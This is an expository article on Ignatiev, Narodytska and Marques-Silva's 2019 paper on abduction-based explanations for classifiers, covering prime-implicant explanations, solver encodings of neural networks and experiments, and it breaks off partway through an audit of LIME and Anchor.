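# "Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models" (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, AAAI 2019)

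## How predictions were explained before the paper

Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva posted *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* in November 2018 and published it at AAAI 2019, a large annual artificial intelligence conference. They proposed to explain a classifier's prediction by a smallest or irreducible set of input values that logically guarantees it, and to find that set with constraint solvers.

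A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Inputs consist of features, each with a range of possible values. An input with a specific value for every feature is an instance, and the class the classifier assigns to it is the prediction.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use a small classifier for university admissions as an example. It has four yes/no features: having prior work experience (W), being a first-time applicant (F), passing the entrance exam (E) and having the grades the university expects (G). It is a naive Bayes classifier, so it starts from a prior probability of admission, here 0.30, and raises or lowers it for each feature separately, according to that feature's error rates. It admits applicants who end at 0.50 or above. An applicant with all four features ends at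 0.997. The classifier admits six of the sixteen possible applicants, exactly those with W and G, or with W, F and E, or with F, E and G. This rule is hard to see in the classifier's parameters, which are one prior and eight error rates.

Some models seem to need no separate explanation. A decision tree tests one feature at each branching, so the tests on the path to a prediction look like the reasons for it. Ignatiev and colleagues distinguish such models from neural networks, support vector machines and Bayesian network classifiers, which don't provide reasons in this way. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, later argued that even decision trees need explaining, because their paths can contain any number of superfluous tests. In one tree for tic-tac-toe positions, a path tests five squares although two of them are enough to determine the prediction.

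### LIME and Anchor

The best-known explanation tools of the time did not examine the model's internals. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes altered copies of an instance by switching off random parts of it (words in a text, patches in an image), runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear function to the outputs. Copies closer to the original have more influence on the fit, and a cap on the number of features keeps the function short. The function's weights are the explanation, so if a classifier diagnoses a patient with flu, sneezing and headache might have positive weights and the absence of fatigue a negative one. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found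 that its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject.

A reader of a LIME explanation cannot tell how far from the instance it applies. For example, a positive weight on "not" in a review that calls a film "not bad" misleads anyone who applies it to a review that calls a film "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaced the weights with an if-then rule, a set of conditions that the instance meets, such as containing the words "not" and "bad". The rule's precision is the probability that the classifier gives the same prediction to another input that meets the conditions, drawn at random from a chosen "perturbation distribution". A rule whose precision reaches a threshold, 0.95 in the paper's experiments, is an anchor. The tool (usually called Anchor) starts from an empty rule, adds conditions one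 at a time, keeps the ten best candidates at each step, and draws samples until it can tell the candidates apart. The rule has no maximum length. As *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out, it grows until it reaches the threshold, which the complete list of the instance's values always does.

Sampling near an instance guarantees nothing about the inputs that were not sampled. Thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion inputs, and the 5,000 samples that Ribeiro and colleagues used when they timed LIME would cover less than 0.0005% of them. Even if every sample gets the same prediction, some of the remaining inputs may get a different one, and a tool that uses only the classifier's outputs cannot rule this out. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They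 suggested estimating how faithful the fit is, but the estimate relies on the same samples.

Anchor does give a statistical guarantee that a rule's true precision reaches the threshold with high probability (95% at the settings Ribeiro and colleagues used). This still allows exceptions in up to 5% of cases, and the guarantee hardly applies to inputs that the perturbation distribution rarely or never produces. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues drew their perturbations from a validation dataset. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) observes that in high dimensions such data cover a negligible fraction of the input space. Ribeiro and colleagues also recognized that two anchors with opposite predictions might apply to the same input. They thought this unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reran their experiments and found such conflicts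 for every dataset and model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee (2024) proved that when there are many features, auditors who see only predictions and explanations may need an enormous number of queries to detect bad explanations.

### Prime implicants and compiled classifiers

Logic supplies a stricter standard. A statement A entails a statement B if B holds in every case where A holds. A conjunction of conditions that entails a formula is an implicant of that formula, and it is prime if dropping any one of its conditions breaks the entailment. In the admissions example, the conjunction of W, F and G is an implicant of "admitted", but it is not prime because W and G alone entail admission. The conjunction of W and G is prime because the classifier rejects some applicants who have W without G and some who have G without W.

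Shih and colleagues built their notion of explanation on this. A PI-explanation (PI for prime implicant) of the prediction for an instance x is a set z of feature values that meets these conditions:

- z is part of x;
- every instance that contains z gets the same prediction as x;
- no proper subset of z has this property.

The applicant with all four features has three PI-explanations: WG, WFE and FEG. Each guarantees admission by itself. Rejections have PI-explanations too. Suppose a first-time applicant has work experience but failed the exam and has poor grades. The only PI-explanation for the rejection is the failed exam together with the poor grades, which guarantee rejection whatever the other two values are. An applicant with none of the four features has five PI-explanations, each a different pair of missing features. Later writers use several names for the same idea, and *On Formal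 Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "abductive explanation", "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason".

Shih and colleagues note that an anchor is a probabilistic extension of a PI-explanation. In the admissions classifier, work experience (W) and a passed exam (E) do not together guarantee admission. An applicant who has both, but who has applied before and has poor grades, gets a probability of 0.12 and is rejected. If fewer than one in twenty of the sampled applicants with W and E are like this, the rule "work experience and a passed exam" has a precision above 0.95 and qualifies as an anchor, even though a rejected applicant can satisfy it. The gap also appears outside toy examples. In the tests of *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), at most a quarter of the explanations from Anchor and another sampling tool were truly sufficient.

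With only sixteen possible applicants, one can find the PI-explanations by going through the table. For larger classifiers, Shih and colleagues first compile the classifier into an ordered decision diagram, a flow chart that tests features one at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "yes" or "no". Unlike in a tree, branches can rejoin. If the order is W, F, E, G, the admissions diagram needs six test nodes where a full tree has fifteen, partly because three routes lead to the same final test of whether the applicant's grades are good. The diagram gives the same decision as the original classifier on every instance, so whatever one proves about the diagram's decisions also holds for the classifier.

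The compilation method goes back to Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche's 2003 work on naive Bayes classifiers. It expands the diagram one feature at a time and merges two nodes whenever the remaining features lead to the same decisions from both. Shih and colleagues extended it to latent-tree classifiers, in which hidden variables may stand between the class and the features. Both kinds of classifier are Bayesian networks, which are graphs that show which variables depend on which in a probability model.

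A recursive procedure then extracts the prime implicants from the diagram. It takes the top feature, say W, and first finds the prime implicants that do not include it. These are the prime implicants of the condition "admitted whether or not W holds", and the example has only one, FEG. It then fixes W to "yes". Admission now requires either G, or F and E, which yields WG and WFE. Fixing W to "no" yields nothing beyond FEG. To explain a single instance, Shih and colleagues skip the branches that contradict its values. This took about 0.02 seconds per instance on four datasets with 15 to 22 features.

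Compilation takes the most computation. For a naive Bayes classifier with n features of at most b values each, the bound on the diagram's size grows as b^(n/2), and for latent-tree classifiers it grows as b^(3n/4). With sixty yes/no features, the bound for naive Bayes is around a billion nodes. Actual diagrams can be much smaller, depending on the parameters and the order of the features. The diagram for a classifier of members of Congress by sixteen votes had 630 nodes.

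Shih and colleagues also proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every such classifier would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which no fast general method is known. Their proof starts from one of these problems, number partitioning, which asks whether positive whole numbers a1, ..., an can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build a classifier with one yes/no feature per number, in which a "yes" on feature i adds ai to the log-odds of the positive class and a "no" subtracts ai. If the two classes start out equally likely, the log-odds of an instance equal the sum of the "yes" numbers minus the sum of the "no" numbers. Flipping every feature reverses the sign, so positive and negative instances come in pairs. Exactly half of all 2^n instances therefore have log-odds above zero, unless some instance has log-odds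 of exactly zero, which happens only if an equal split exists. Counting the positive instances in a decision diagram takes time proportional to the diagram's size, so a fast compiler would give a fast test for equal splits.

Ignatiev and colleagues called this work a first step towards explanations with guarantees, but objected that the compiled diagram can be exponentially large in the worst case and that the approach is restricted to Bayesian network classifiers. The restriction comes from the compilation algorithms. The definition of a PI-explanation refers only to the function from instances to decisions, so it would apply equally to a neural network, though using it there would require a way to compute the explanations.

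### Abduction and constraint solvers

Ignatiev and colleagues drew on two older bodies of work. One was logic-based abduction, which formalizes reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. An abduction problem consists of a background theory, an observation and a set of candidate hypotheses. A solution is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation.

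Suppose the theory includes the rules that rain makes the lawn wet and that the sprinkler makes the lawn wet, and the observation is a wet lawn. "It rained" is a solution, and so is "the sprinkler ran". The two together also entail the observation, but one of them is unnecessary, so the usual goal is a solution that is irreducible or has the lowest cost. A solution must also be consistent with the theory, because a contradiction entails everything. If the theory also included the fact that it did not rain, adding "it rained" would create a contradiction, which would entail the wet lawn and every other statement.

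Logicians knew of the link between abduction and prime implicants by the early 1990s. If the hypotheses are the values in an assignment that makes a formula true, and the observation is the formula, then the irreducible solutions are the prime implicants contained in the assignment. The hypotheses are consistent because the assignment makes them all true. Ignatiev and colleagues believed they were the first to apply abduction in explainable AI. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, who defend the connection, report in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) that the exact relation between explanations of classifiers and logic-based abduction has since become controversial.

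The other body of work was constraint solving. A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a propositional formula makes the formula true. The problem is NP-complete, yet by Marques-Silva's account modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers accept formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as "x + y < 2, and either x > 3 or p". MILP (mixed integer linear programming) solvers work on linear inequalities over real, integer and 0/1 variables. They decide whether any values satisfy all the inequalities and, if given a linear quantity to minimise, find the values that do so. Given enough time, all three kinds of solver return exact answers.

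Such a solver can check entailment. A entails B exactly when no case makes A true and B false, so one gives the solver "A and not B" and sees whether it finds a solution. To check that W and G guarantee admission, one searches for a rejected applicant who has both. The solver finds none, which proves the guarantee for every applicant without listing them. For W and E it finds a counterexample, the applicant with work experience, a passed exam, poor grades and an earlier application.

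## The paper's definition and algorithms

To explain a prediction, Ignatiev and colleagues first write the classifier as a formula ℱ that links the features to the output. C is the conjunction of the instance's feature values, and ℰ is the statement that the output is the predicted class. (ℱ and ℰ are not the features F and E of the admissions example.) For the admissions classifier, ℱ could be the condition that the output is "admitted" if and only if the applicant has W and G, or W, F and E, or F, E and G. For the applicant with all four features, C is "W and F and E and G", and ℰ is "admitted".

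This is an abduction problem in which ℱ is the background theory, ℰ is the observation, and the values in C are the candidate hypotheses. An explanation is a solution to this problem, a subset Cm of C that is consistent with ℱ and, together with ℱ, entails ℰ.

An explanation is subset-minimal if, after removing any value from it, the remaining values no longer entail the prediction. Later papers call a subset-minimal explanation an abductive explanation, or AXp. An explanation is cardinality-minimal if no other explanation of the same prediction has fewer values.

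### From abduction to prime implicants

The consistency condition holds automatically. A classifier returns an output for every input, so running it on the instance gives every variable a value, and these values make both C and ℱ true. They also make every subset of C true, so no subset can contradict ℱ. The slides of the AAAI talk by Ignatiev and colleagues mark the condition as a tautology. Ignatiev and colleagues also ask which feature values guarantee a class in general, without reference to an instance. The condition would matter there because the hypotheses include both "yes" and "no" for every feature, and a set containing both for the same feature would contradict itself.

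The remaining condition, entailment, requires ℰ to be true whenever Cm and ℱ are both true. Equivalently, "ℱ implies ℰ" must be true whenever Cm is true, so Cm must be an implicant of "ℱ implies ℰ". A subset-minimal explanation is therefore a prime implicant of "ℱ implies ℰ" that consists of values from C, and a cardinality-minimal explanation is a shortest such prime implicant.

At least one explanation always exists, because C entails the prediction and one can drop values from it until dropping any other would break the entailment. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) proves this for classifiers with yes/no features. The explanation is empty if the classifier gives every input the same class.

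The derivation does not require yes/no features. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a classifier that takes two integers and outputs 2 if neither is positive, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) the output is 1, and there are two explanations, "the first integer is 3" and "the second integer is 2". Each covers infinitely many inputs. Any positive integer would work in place of 3 or 2, but an explanation can contain only values from the instance, so each is narrower than it needs to be.

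The method needs a classifier that can be written as constraints and a solver that can answer entailment queries about those constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues call it model-agnostic because it works with any classifier of this kind. LIME is model-agnostic in a stronger sense because, unlike the abductive method, it does not require the model's parameters.

### What was new

The notion of explanation was not new. For yes/no features and two classes, it coincides with the PI-explanations that Shih and colleagues had posted six months earlier. Darwiche and Hirth, who renamed them "sufficient reasons", credit Shih and colleagues with the idea, as does *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023). Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva do not dispute this. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), which they wrote with Izza, Huang and colleagues, has a footnote that places the first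 PI-explanations in the work on Bayesian networks and describes the abduction paper as independent work on more general classifiers. They did know of Shih and colleagues' paper by the time they published theirs, because they cite it and compare their explanations with its results.

Ignatiev and colleagues extended the idea to any model that can be expressed as constraints, connected it with abduction, and computed explanations on demand. They give the model's equations to a solver, without the compilation that Shih and colleagues rely on. This made the definition usable for neural networks, but every new explanation requires new solver calls.

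Abduction matters more for the paper's algorithms than for its definition. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls the abduction and prime implicant views equivalent, but prefers abduction as the more general framework because it also covers non-Boolean classifiers and regression models. Abduction still gives the same guarantee as prime implicants, because consistency is automatic. Abduction's contribution was an existing method for finding the smallest explanation.

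### Algorithm 1: dropping one feature at a time

Algorithm 1 computes a subset-minimal explanation. It starts with all of C and goes through the features one by one. For each feature, it uses the solver to check whether ℱ, "not ℰ" and the other remaining values can all hold together. If they cannot, the other remaining values still guarantee the prediction, so the algorithm drops the feature. If they can, some input has those values and a different prediction, so the algorithm keeps the feature.

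Take the applicant with all four features, and try the features in the order W, F, E, G:

- Without W, the values F, E and G still guarantee admission, so W goes.
- Without F, only E and G remain. The classifier rejects an applicant who has just these two (with an admission probability of 0.14), so F stays.
- Without E, only F and G remain. An applicant with just these two gets 0.29 and is also a reject, so E stays.
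- Without G, only F and E remain. An applicant with just these two gets 0.006, so G stays.

The result is FEG. If the order is F, E, W, G instead, the algorithm drops F, because W, E and G guarantee admission, and then drops E, because W and G are enough to guarantee it. It keeps W and G because neither is enough alone, and returns WG. For this applicant, orders that start with W lead to FEG, those that start with G lead to WFE, and those that start with F or E lead to WG. All three explanations are subset-minimal, but only WG is cardinality-minimal, and half of the 24 possible orders don't lead to it.

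The applicant did not need to pass the exam, but a reader who sees only FEG might conclude otherwise. Darwiche and Hirth call a value necessary if it occurs in every explanation of the decision, and they prove that changing one necessary value alone always changes the decision. This applicant has no necessary values, since no feature appears in all of WG, WFE and FEG. A single explanation gives values that are enough for the prediction, but a reader needs all the explanations to know what the prediction depends on.

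The algorithm never has to recheck a feature it kept, so one solver call per feature is enough. As Izza and colleagues point out, the guarantee is monotone, meaning that if some of the instance's values guarantee the prediction, adding more of its values cannot undo this. In the trace above, F stayed because a rejected applicant had both E and G. Later steps can only remove values, and that applicant will still match whatever is left of E and G, so F is still needed. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents the same loop as a standard algorithm for general neural networks, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) removes features in the same way.

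### Algorithm 2: finding a smallest explanation

Algorithm 2 computes a cardinality-minimal explanation. It keeps a list of conflicts, which are sets of features from which every explanation must include at least one. In each round the algorithm computes a smallest hitting set h, which is a smallest set that shares at least one feature with every conflict on the list. It then uses the solver to check whether the instance's values for h guarantee the prediction. If they do, it returns h. Otherwise, the solver supplies a counterexample, an input that has these values but gets a different prediction. The features on which the counterexample differs from the instance form a new conflict.

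For the applicant with all four features, the rounds might go like this:

| Round | Smallest hitting set | Rejected applicant that the solver finds | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none of the features | has W and F, lacks E and G | {E, G} |
| 2 | {G} | has F and G, lacks W and E | {W, E} |
| 3 | {E} | has W and E, lacks F and G | {F, G} |
| 4 | {F, E} | has F and E, lacks W and G | {W, G} |
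| 5 | {W, G} | none exists | |

By round 4 no single feature hits all the conflicts, so the algorithm tries pairs. In round 5 the solver finds no counterexample, and the algorithm returns WG.

This result must be smallest because every explanation includes at least one feature from each conflict. The conflict {E, G} came from a rejected applicant who has the same values for W and F as the instance. An explanation with neither E nor G could contain only W and F, so the rejected applicant would match it and it would not guarantee admission. The same reasoning applies to every conflict, so every explanation is a hitting set. Since h is a smallest hitting set, no explanation can have fewer features than h, and once h passes the solver's test, it is a smallest explanation. The search must also end because a new conflict never contains a feature of the h that led to it, so the same h cannot come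 up twice.

The number of rounds depends on which counterexamples the solver finds. Each counterexample in the table differs from the instance in only two features. If the solver always returned the applicant who lacks every feature outside h, the conflicts would be larger and exclude fewer candidates, and reaching WG could take eleven rounds.

Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016) developed this scheme for abduction in general in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*. One variant of their algorithm shrinks counterexamples to obtain smaller conflicts. In general abduction, a proposed set may contradict the background theory, and their algorithm avoids such sets when it computes h. An older method checked for contradictions afterwards with a second solver call. On one test problem, the older method needed 2,242 rounds and theirs needed 35. A classifier and part of an instance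 can never contradict each other, so Algorithm 2 doesn't need to avoid or check for contradictions.

The implementation finds the smallest hitting sets with RC2, a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver built on SAT technology. A MaxSAT solver takes hard clauses, all of which a solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, of which it satisfies as many as possible. Each conflict becomes a hard clause, such as "E or G is in the set", and each feature gets a soft clause, such as "E is not in the set". The best solution therefore leaves out as many features as the conflicts allow. If the classifier is itself a propositional formula, an existing SAT-based abduction solver can do the whole computation.

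### What a smallest explanation costs

Algorithm 1 makes n solver calls for n features. Algorithm 2 may need exponentially many, because in the worst case it tries a large share of the 2^n possible sets of features. With 16 features, Algorithm 1 makes 16 calls, while Algorithm 2 makes at most 65,536.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the gap completely, because, as Ignatiev and colleagues note, finding a cardinality-minimal explanation is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Researchers believe such problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem, such as SAT, in a single step. The difficulty comes from two nested searches. The outer search looks for a set of at most k features, and for each candidate set, the inner search has to rule out a counterexample among all the values of the remaining features.

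How hard the problem is depends on the model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked this out for models with yes/no features:

- For neural networks with ReLU units (the kind that Ignatiev and colleagues explain), it is coNP-complete to check whether a given set of values guarantees the prediction. Deciding whether a set of at most k values does so is complete for the second level of the hierarchy.
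- For decision trees, the check takes polynomial time, but deciding whether k values are enough is NP-complete. Algorithm 1 is therefore fast on trees, while no fast method is known for the smallest explanation.
- For perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, both problems take polynomial time. One ranks the features by how strongly their values support the prediction and checks whether the top k are enough.

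The admissions classifier can be treated like a perceptron, because a naive Bayes classifier adds up one contribution to the log-odds per feature. Changing G from "yes" to "no" divides the odds of admission by about 260. The factor is 216 for W, about 9 for F and about 4 for E. G and W have the largest factors, so ranking the features gives WG without a search for counterexamples.

The results for neural networks also show that Algorithm 1 can be slow even though it makes only a "linear number of calls". As *Explaining, Fast and Slow* stresses, each call is itself a hard problem, and it gets harder as networks grow.

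### Encoding a neural network

Each layer of the networks in the paper computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and replaces negative results with zero, a step called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). If x is the vector of inputs, A the matrix of weights and b the vector of constants, the layer's output is y = max(Ax + b, 0). The maximum is not a linear function, and MILP solvers accept only linear constraints.

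Ignatiev and colleagues take their solution from Fischetti and Jo (2017), *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, who mention that others had independently proposed a similar model. Every unit gets an extra real variable s and a variable z that is either 0 or 1, with these constraints:

- Ax + b = y − s
- y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

So y holds the positive part of the sum and s the negative part, and z forces one of them to be zero. One unit in the paper's example computes 2x1 − x2 − 1 before the ReLU. For the input (1, 0), the sum is 1, so y − s = 1. Setting z = 1 would force y to be 0 and s to be −1, which the constraints forbid. So z must be 0, which gives s = 0 and y = 1, the correct output. For the input (0, 1), the sum is −2. Setting z = 0 would require y = −2, so z must be 1, which gives y = 0 and s = 2.

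Without z, one could add the same amount to y and s and still satisfy the equation. For the input (1, 0), y = 6 and s = 5 would satisfy it just as y = 1 and s = 0 do. The solver could then return counterexamples that the real network never produces, and Algorithm 1 would keep features that it could have dropped.

ℱ encodes the whole network by combining the constraints of every layer, with the y of each layer used as the x of the next. Fischetti and Jo observe that these constraints always have a solution, because any input within the permitted ranges determines the outputs of all the units. The abduction problem is automatically consistent for the same reason. ℱ also includes the input ranges, so the guarantee covers only inputs within them. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* makes this explicit by defining an explanation over all values between a lower and an upper bound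 for each feature.

The z variables make the running time exponential. Once all of them have values, only a linear problem remains, but twenty units allow about a million combinations, and the solver has to rule out most of them without trying each one. Good bounds on the units' values help. Fischetti and Jo gave a solver five minutes to find a small change to an image of a digit that would make a network misclassify it. On their largest network, with 70 hidden units, it found a provably smallest change in 7% of the runs, and in 67% after they tightened the bounds. Ignatiev and colleagues chose the encoding partly because MILP solvers accept conditions such as "if z = 1" directly. An older formulation replaces each condition with an inequality containing a large constant, and the user has to work out good bounds to choose that constant.

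Classification networks often end with a softmax layer, which turns the outputs o1, ..., ok into positive numbers that add up to one by dividing each e^oi by the sum of all the exponentials. MILP cannot express softmax, but the encoding can leave it out. A larger oi has a larger exponential, and the divisor is the same for every class, so the class with the largest output before softmax also has the largest output after it. If there are two classes and the network predicts class 1, "not ℰ" is the linear inequality o2 ≥ o1, provided a tie counts as a changed prediction.

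Ignatiev and colleagues tried the MILP solver CPLEX and the SMT solver Yices2 on the entailment queries about networks. Yices2 had done best in a preliminary comparison of four SMT solvers. Successive queries share all of ℱ and differ only in which feature values they include, so the solver should be able to add and remove constraints without starting over. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of more efficient engines for reasoning about neural networks but did not test them, because their procedure relies on this incremental access.

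## What the first experiments showed

Ignatiev and colleagues ran both algorithms on a laptop, using twelve tabular datasets and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The tabular datasets have 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 instances each. For each dataset they trained a network with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units, and every network was at least 92% accurate. They tried to explain the prediction for every instance, using either CPLEX or Yices2 as the solver. They counted a run as successful only if it finished the whole dataset within 1,800 seconds, which allows an average of about 2.6 seconds per instance in the largest tabular dataset and 11 in the smallest.

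### Explanation sizes and running times

With CPLEX, Algorithm 1 succeeded on all twelve datasets. Its subset-minimal explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average, ranging from 28.5% for voting records to about 87% for the "glass" dataset. Explanation size varied more between individual instances. In the "australian" dataset, which has 14 features, one value was enough to guarantee some predictions, while others needed all 14. Nine of the twelve datasets had at least one instance from which the algorithm could not drop any feature. The only explanation for such an instance is its full list of values, which guarantees the prediction for that instance alone.

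The cardinality-minimal explanations from Algorithm 2 contained 52.6% of the features on average, but this figure covers only nine datasets. On the other three ("australian", "auto" and "backache") the algorithm ran out of time with both solvers. On the nine datasets that it finished, subset-minimal explanations average 58.2%, so the real saving is less than six percentage points. Four of the nine show what the saving cost with CPLEX:

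| Dataset (features) | Average size, subset-minimal | Seconds per explanation | Average size, cardinality-minimal | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer (9) | 5.15 | 0.20 | 4.86 | 0.41 |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| voting (16) | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |

On the hepatitis dataset, Algorithm 2 produced explanations with two fewer features but took almost fifty times as long. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the overall advantage of smallest explanations "seems questionable" and recommended subset-minimal ones.

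Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva also wrote that the MILP solver, CPLEX, "consistently outperforms its SMT rival", Yices2, but their results do not quite support this. For subset-minimal explanations, Yices2 was faster on average on the voting records (0.04 seconds against 0.13) and slightly faster on "heart-statlog" (0.13 against 0.15). CPLEX was faster on average on the other datasets, and its times varied much less. Its slowest subset-minimal explanation on any dataset took 2.75 seconds, whereas Yices2 took a minute for one instance of "cleve" and did not finish "cleveland". For cardinality-minimal explanations, CPLEX was faster on average on every dataset that both solvers finished, and it finished two more datasets.

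### The comparison on voting records

The voting dataset contains sixteen votes by each member of the US House of Representatives, and the classifier predicts the member's party. Shih and colleagues had already used this dataset to explain why their naive Bayes classifier labelled one congressman a Republican. That decision has 30 PI-explanations, and the two shortest contain nine votes each. One of these two consists of four yes votes, including those on crime and aid to El Salvador, and five no votes, including the one on the MX missile.

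Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same dataset and explained each network's prediction for the same congressman. The subset-minimal explanations contained only three to five votes, which the researchers called an "impressive result". They suggested that neural networks may generalize better than Bayesian networks, or may allow a more "aggressive" interpretation. In summarizing the experiments, they again described their explanations as smaller than state-of-the-art ones.

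However, the difference comes from the classifiers, not the explanation methods. Both methods find prime implicants, so for the same classifier, their explanations would come from the same list. Shih and colleagues computed all 506 PI-explanations of their classifier's decisions, and none has fewer than nine votes, so Algorithm 1 could not have found a shorter one for that classifier. The networks have shorter explanations because they compute different functions, in which a few votes can determine the output regardless of the others.

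A classifier can have short explanations and still generalize poorly. One that used only the vote on physicians' fees would have a one-vote explanation for every member of Congress, however often it was wrong. Each of the four networks had a different explanation for the same congressman, and Ignatiev and colleagues note that randomness in training can produce networks that compute different functions.

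### Handwritten digits and the order of pixels

MNIST images have 28 × 28 pixels, which gives each instance 784 features. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3 or 1 and 7. CPLEX took 52.86 seconds on average to find a subset-minimal explanation, while none of the SMT solvers they tried found one within an hour. Neither CPLEX nor the SMT solvers found a cardinality-minimal explanation in that time. The subset-minimal explanations contained between 46.4% and 80.3% of the pixels, with a mean of 63.92%, or about 500 pixels.

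The pixels that remain depend on the order in which Algorithm 1 tries them. It first tried them from the top left corner to the bottom right. When it tests an early pixel, all the later ones still have their original values, which are usually enough to guarantee the prediction. The algorithm therefore removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues conceded that this explanation, though "perfectly correct from the logical perspective", might not satisfy some users, because it gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit.

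Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva replied that removing pixels in a different order may give better pictures. They tried starting with the pixels farthest from the centre, on the assumption that the important information in an image is usually near the middle. They also tried removing dark pixels before the light ones, which form the digit. But none of their explanations for a 1 followed the shape of the digit exactly. The area of a 1 often lies inside the area of some 3, so the explanation also needs pixels outside the 1 to rule out a 3. They added that users could ask for several explanations or give some features priority over others.

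All these pictures carry the same logical guarantee, so the classifier gives no reason to prefer one over another. If a user tries different orders for discarding pixels until the result looks sensible, it looks that way partly because of the order chosen. A reader who sees an explanation concentrated in the middle of the image could conclude that the network relies on the middle, when the user had told the algorithm to discard the edges first.

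### Whether people find the explanations readable

Ignatiev and colleagues measured the quality of an explanation by its number of features, because smaller explanations are generally thought to be easier to understand. They did not show their explanations to any human readers, and no user study of abductive explanations for a trained classifier seems to have appeared since. Human evaluation is rare in the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found some form of it in only 128 of 18,254 papers.

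The closest experiment used explanations from hand-written logic programs. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught participants to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti, for example by whether a cactus grows slowly. For each kind, participants saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group read full explanations. Other groups read explanations with the irrelevant details removed, with details merged into broader ones (such as "water or mud" for a habitat), or with both changes. Removing details significantly shortened answer times, and merging them significantly improved accuracy.

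Algorithm 1 also removes details, so it may save readers some effort, but it cannot merge details because an abductive explanation can contain only values from the instance. The experiment is only indirect evidence that Algorithm 1 helps readers, because the explanations in the experiment also showed the steps of a rule written by a person. An abductive explanation of a neural network lists only values and does not show how the network combines them.

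Other experiments on rules give mixed support to the idea that shorter is better. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) found that almost every increase in an explanation's complexity made people slower, and that extra lines and new concepts had a much larger effect than repeated variables. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) asked crowdworkers which of two rules they found more plausible. They did not favour the shorter rules on any of four datasets, and on two they clearly preferred the longer ones. The two results are compatible because finding a rule plausible is different from understanding it. Still, the number of features is at best a rough measure of how useful an explanation is.

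Few people could make sense of an explanation that lists 500 pixel values, so size is a problem for large inputs. Izza and colleagues later acknowledged that explanations may be too large for human decision makers to understand, and that computing the smallest ones is not a realistic solution.

### The audit of LIME and Anchor

In the abduction paper, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva also suggested using their method to check heuristic explainers such as LIME and Anchor, which rely on sampling. Within months, they used it to check both tools on boosted trees, a widely used kind of model, in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). A boosted tree model has several small decision trees for each class. Each tree gives the input a score, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. In the solver's encoding, each path through a tree becomes a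 constraint that sets the tree's score for inputs that follow that path.

A toy model with a single one-question tree for each of seven classes of animal illustrates the problem. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation is that the animal has no hair, teeth or fins and gives no milk. But a toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. Two features that Anchor's explanation omits account for the difference. The toad's lack of a tail raises its amphibian score to 0.0079, and its lack of venom lowers its reptile score to −0.0445.

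Ignatiev and colleagues repaired the rule with XPlainer, the tool they built for the audit. It runs Algorithm 1 but tries to drop the features outside Anchor's rule first, to keep the result close to the original. The repaired explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Under these conditions every other class scores below −0.05, so the model predicts "reptile" even if the animal is not venomous.

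For the audit itself, Ignatiev and colleagues trained models with 50 trees per class, each of depth 3, on five datasets about people. The task was to predict high income ("adult"), bad loans ("lending"), reoffending ("recidivism" and "compas") or credit risk ("german"). They obtained an explanation from LIME and from Anchor for every distinct instance and sorted each into one of three groups:

- An optimistic explanation does not guarantee the prediction, because some input matches it and gets a different one.
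- A pessimistic explanation guarantees the prediction but contains features that it does not need.
- A realistic explanation guarantees the prediction and is subset-minimal.

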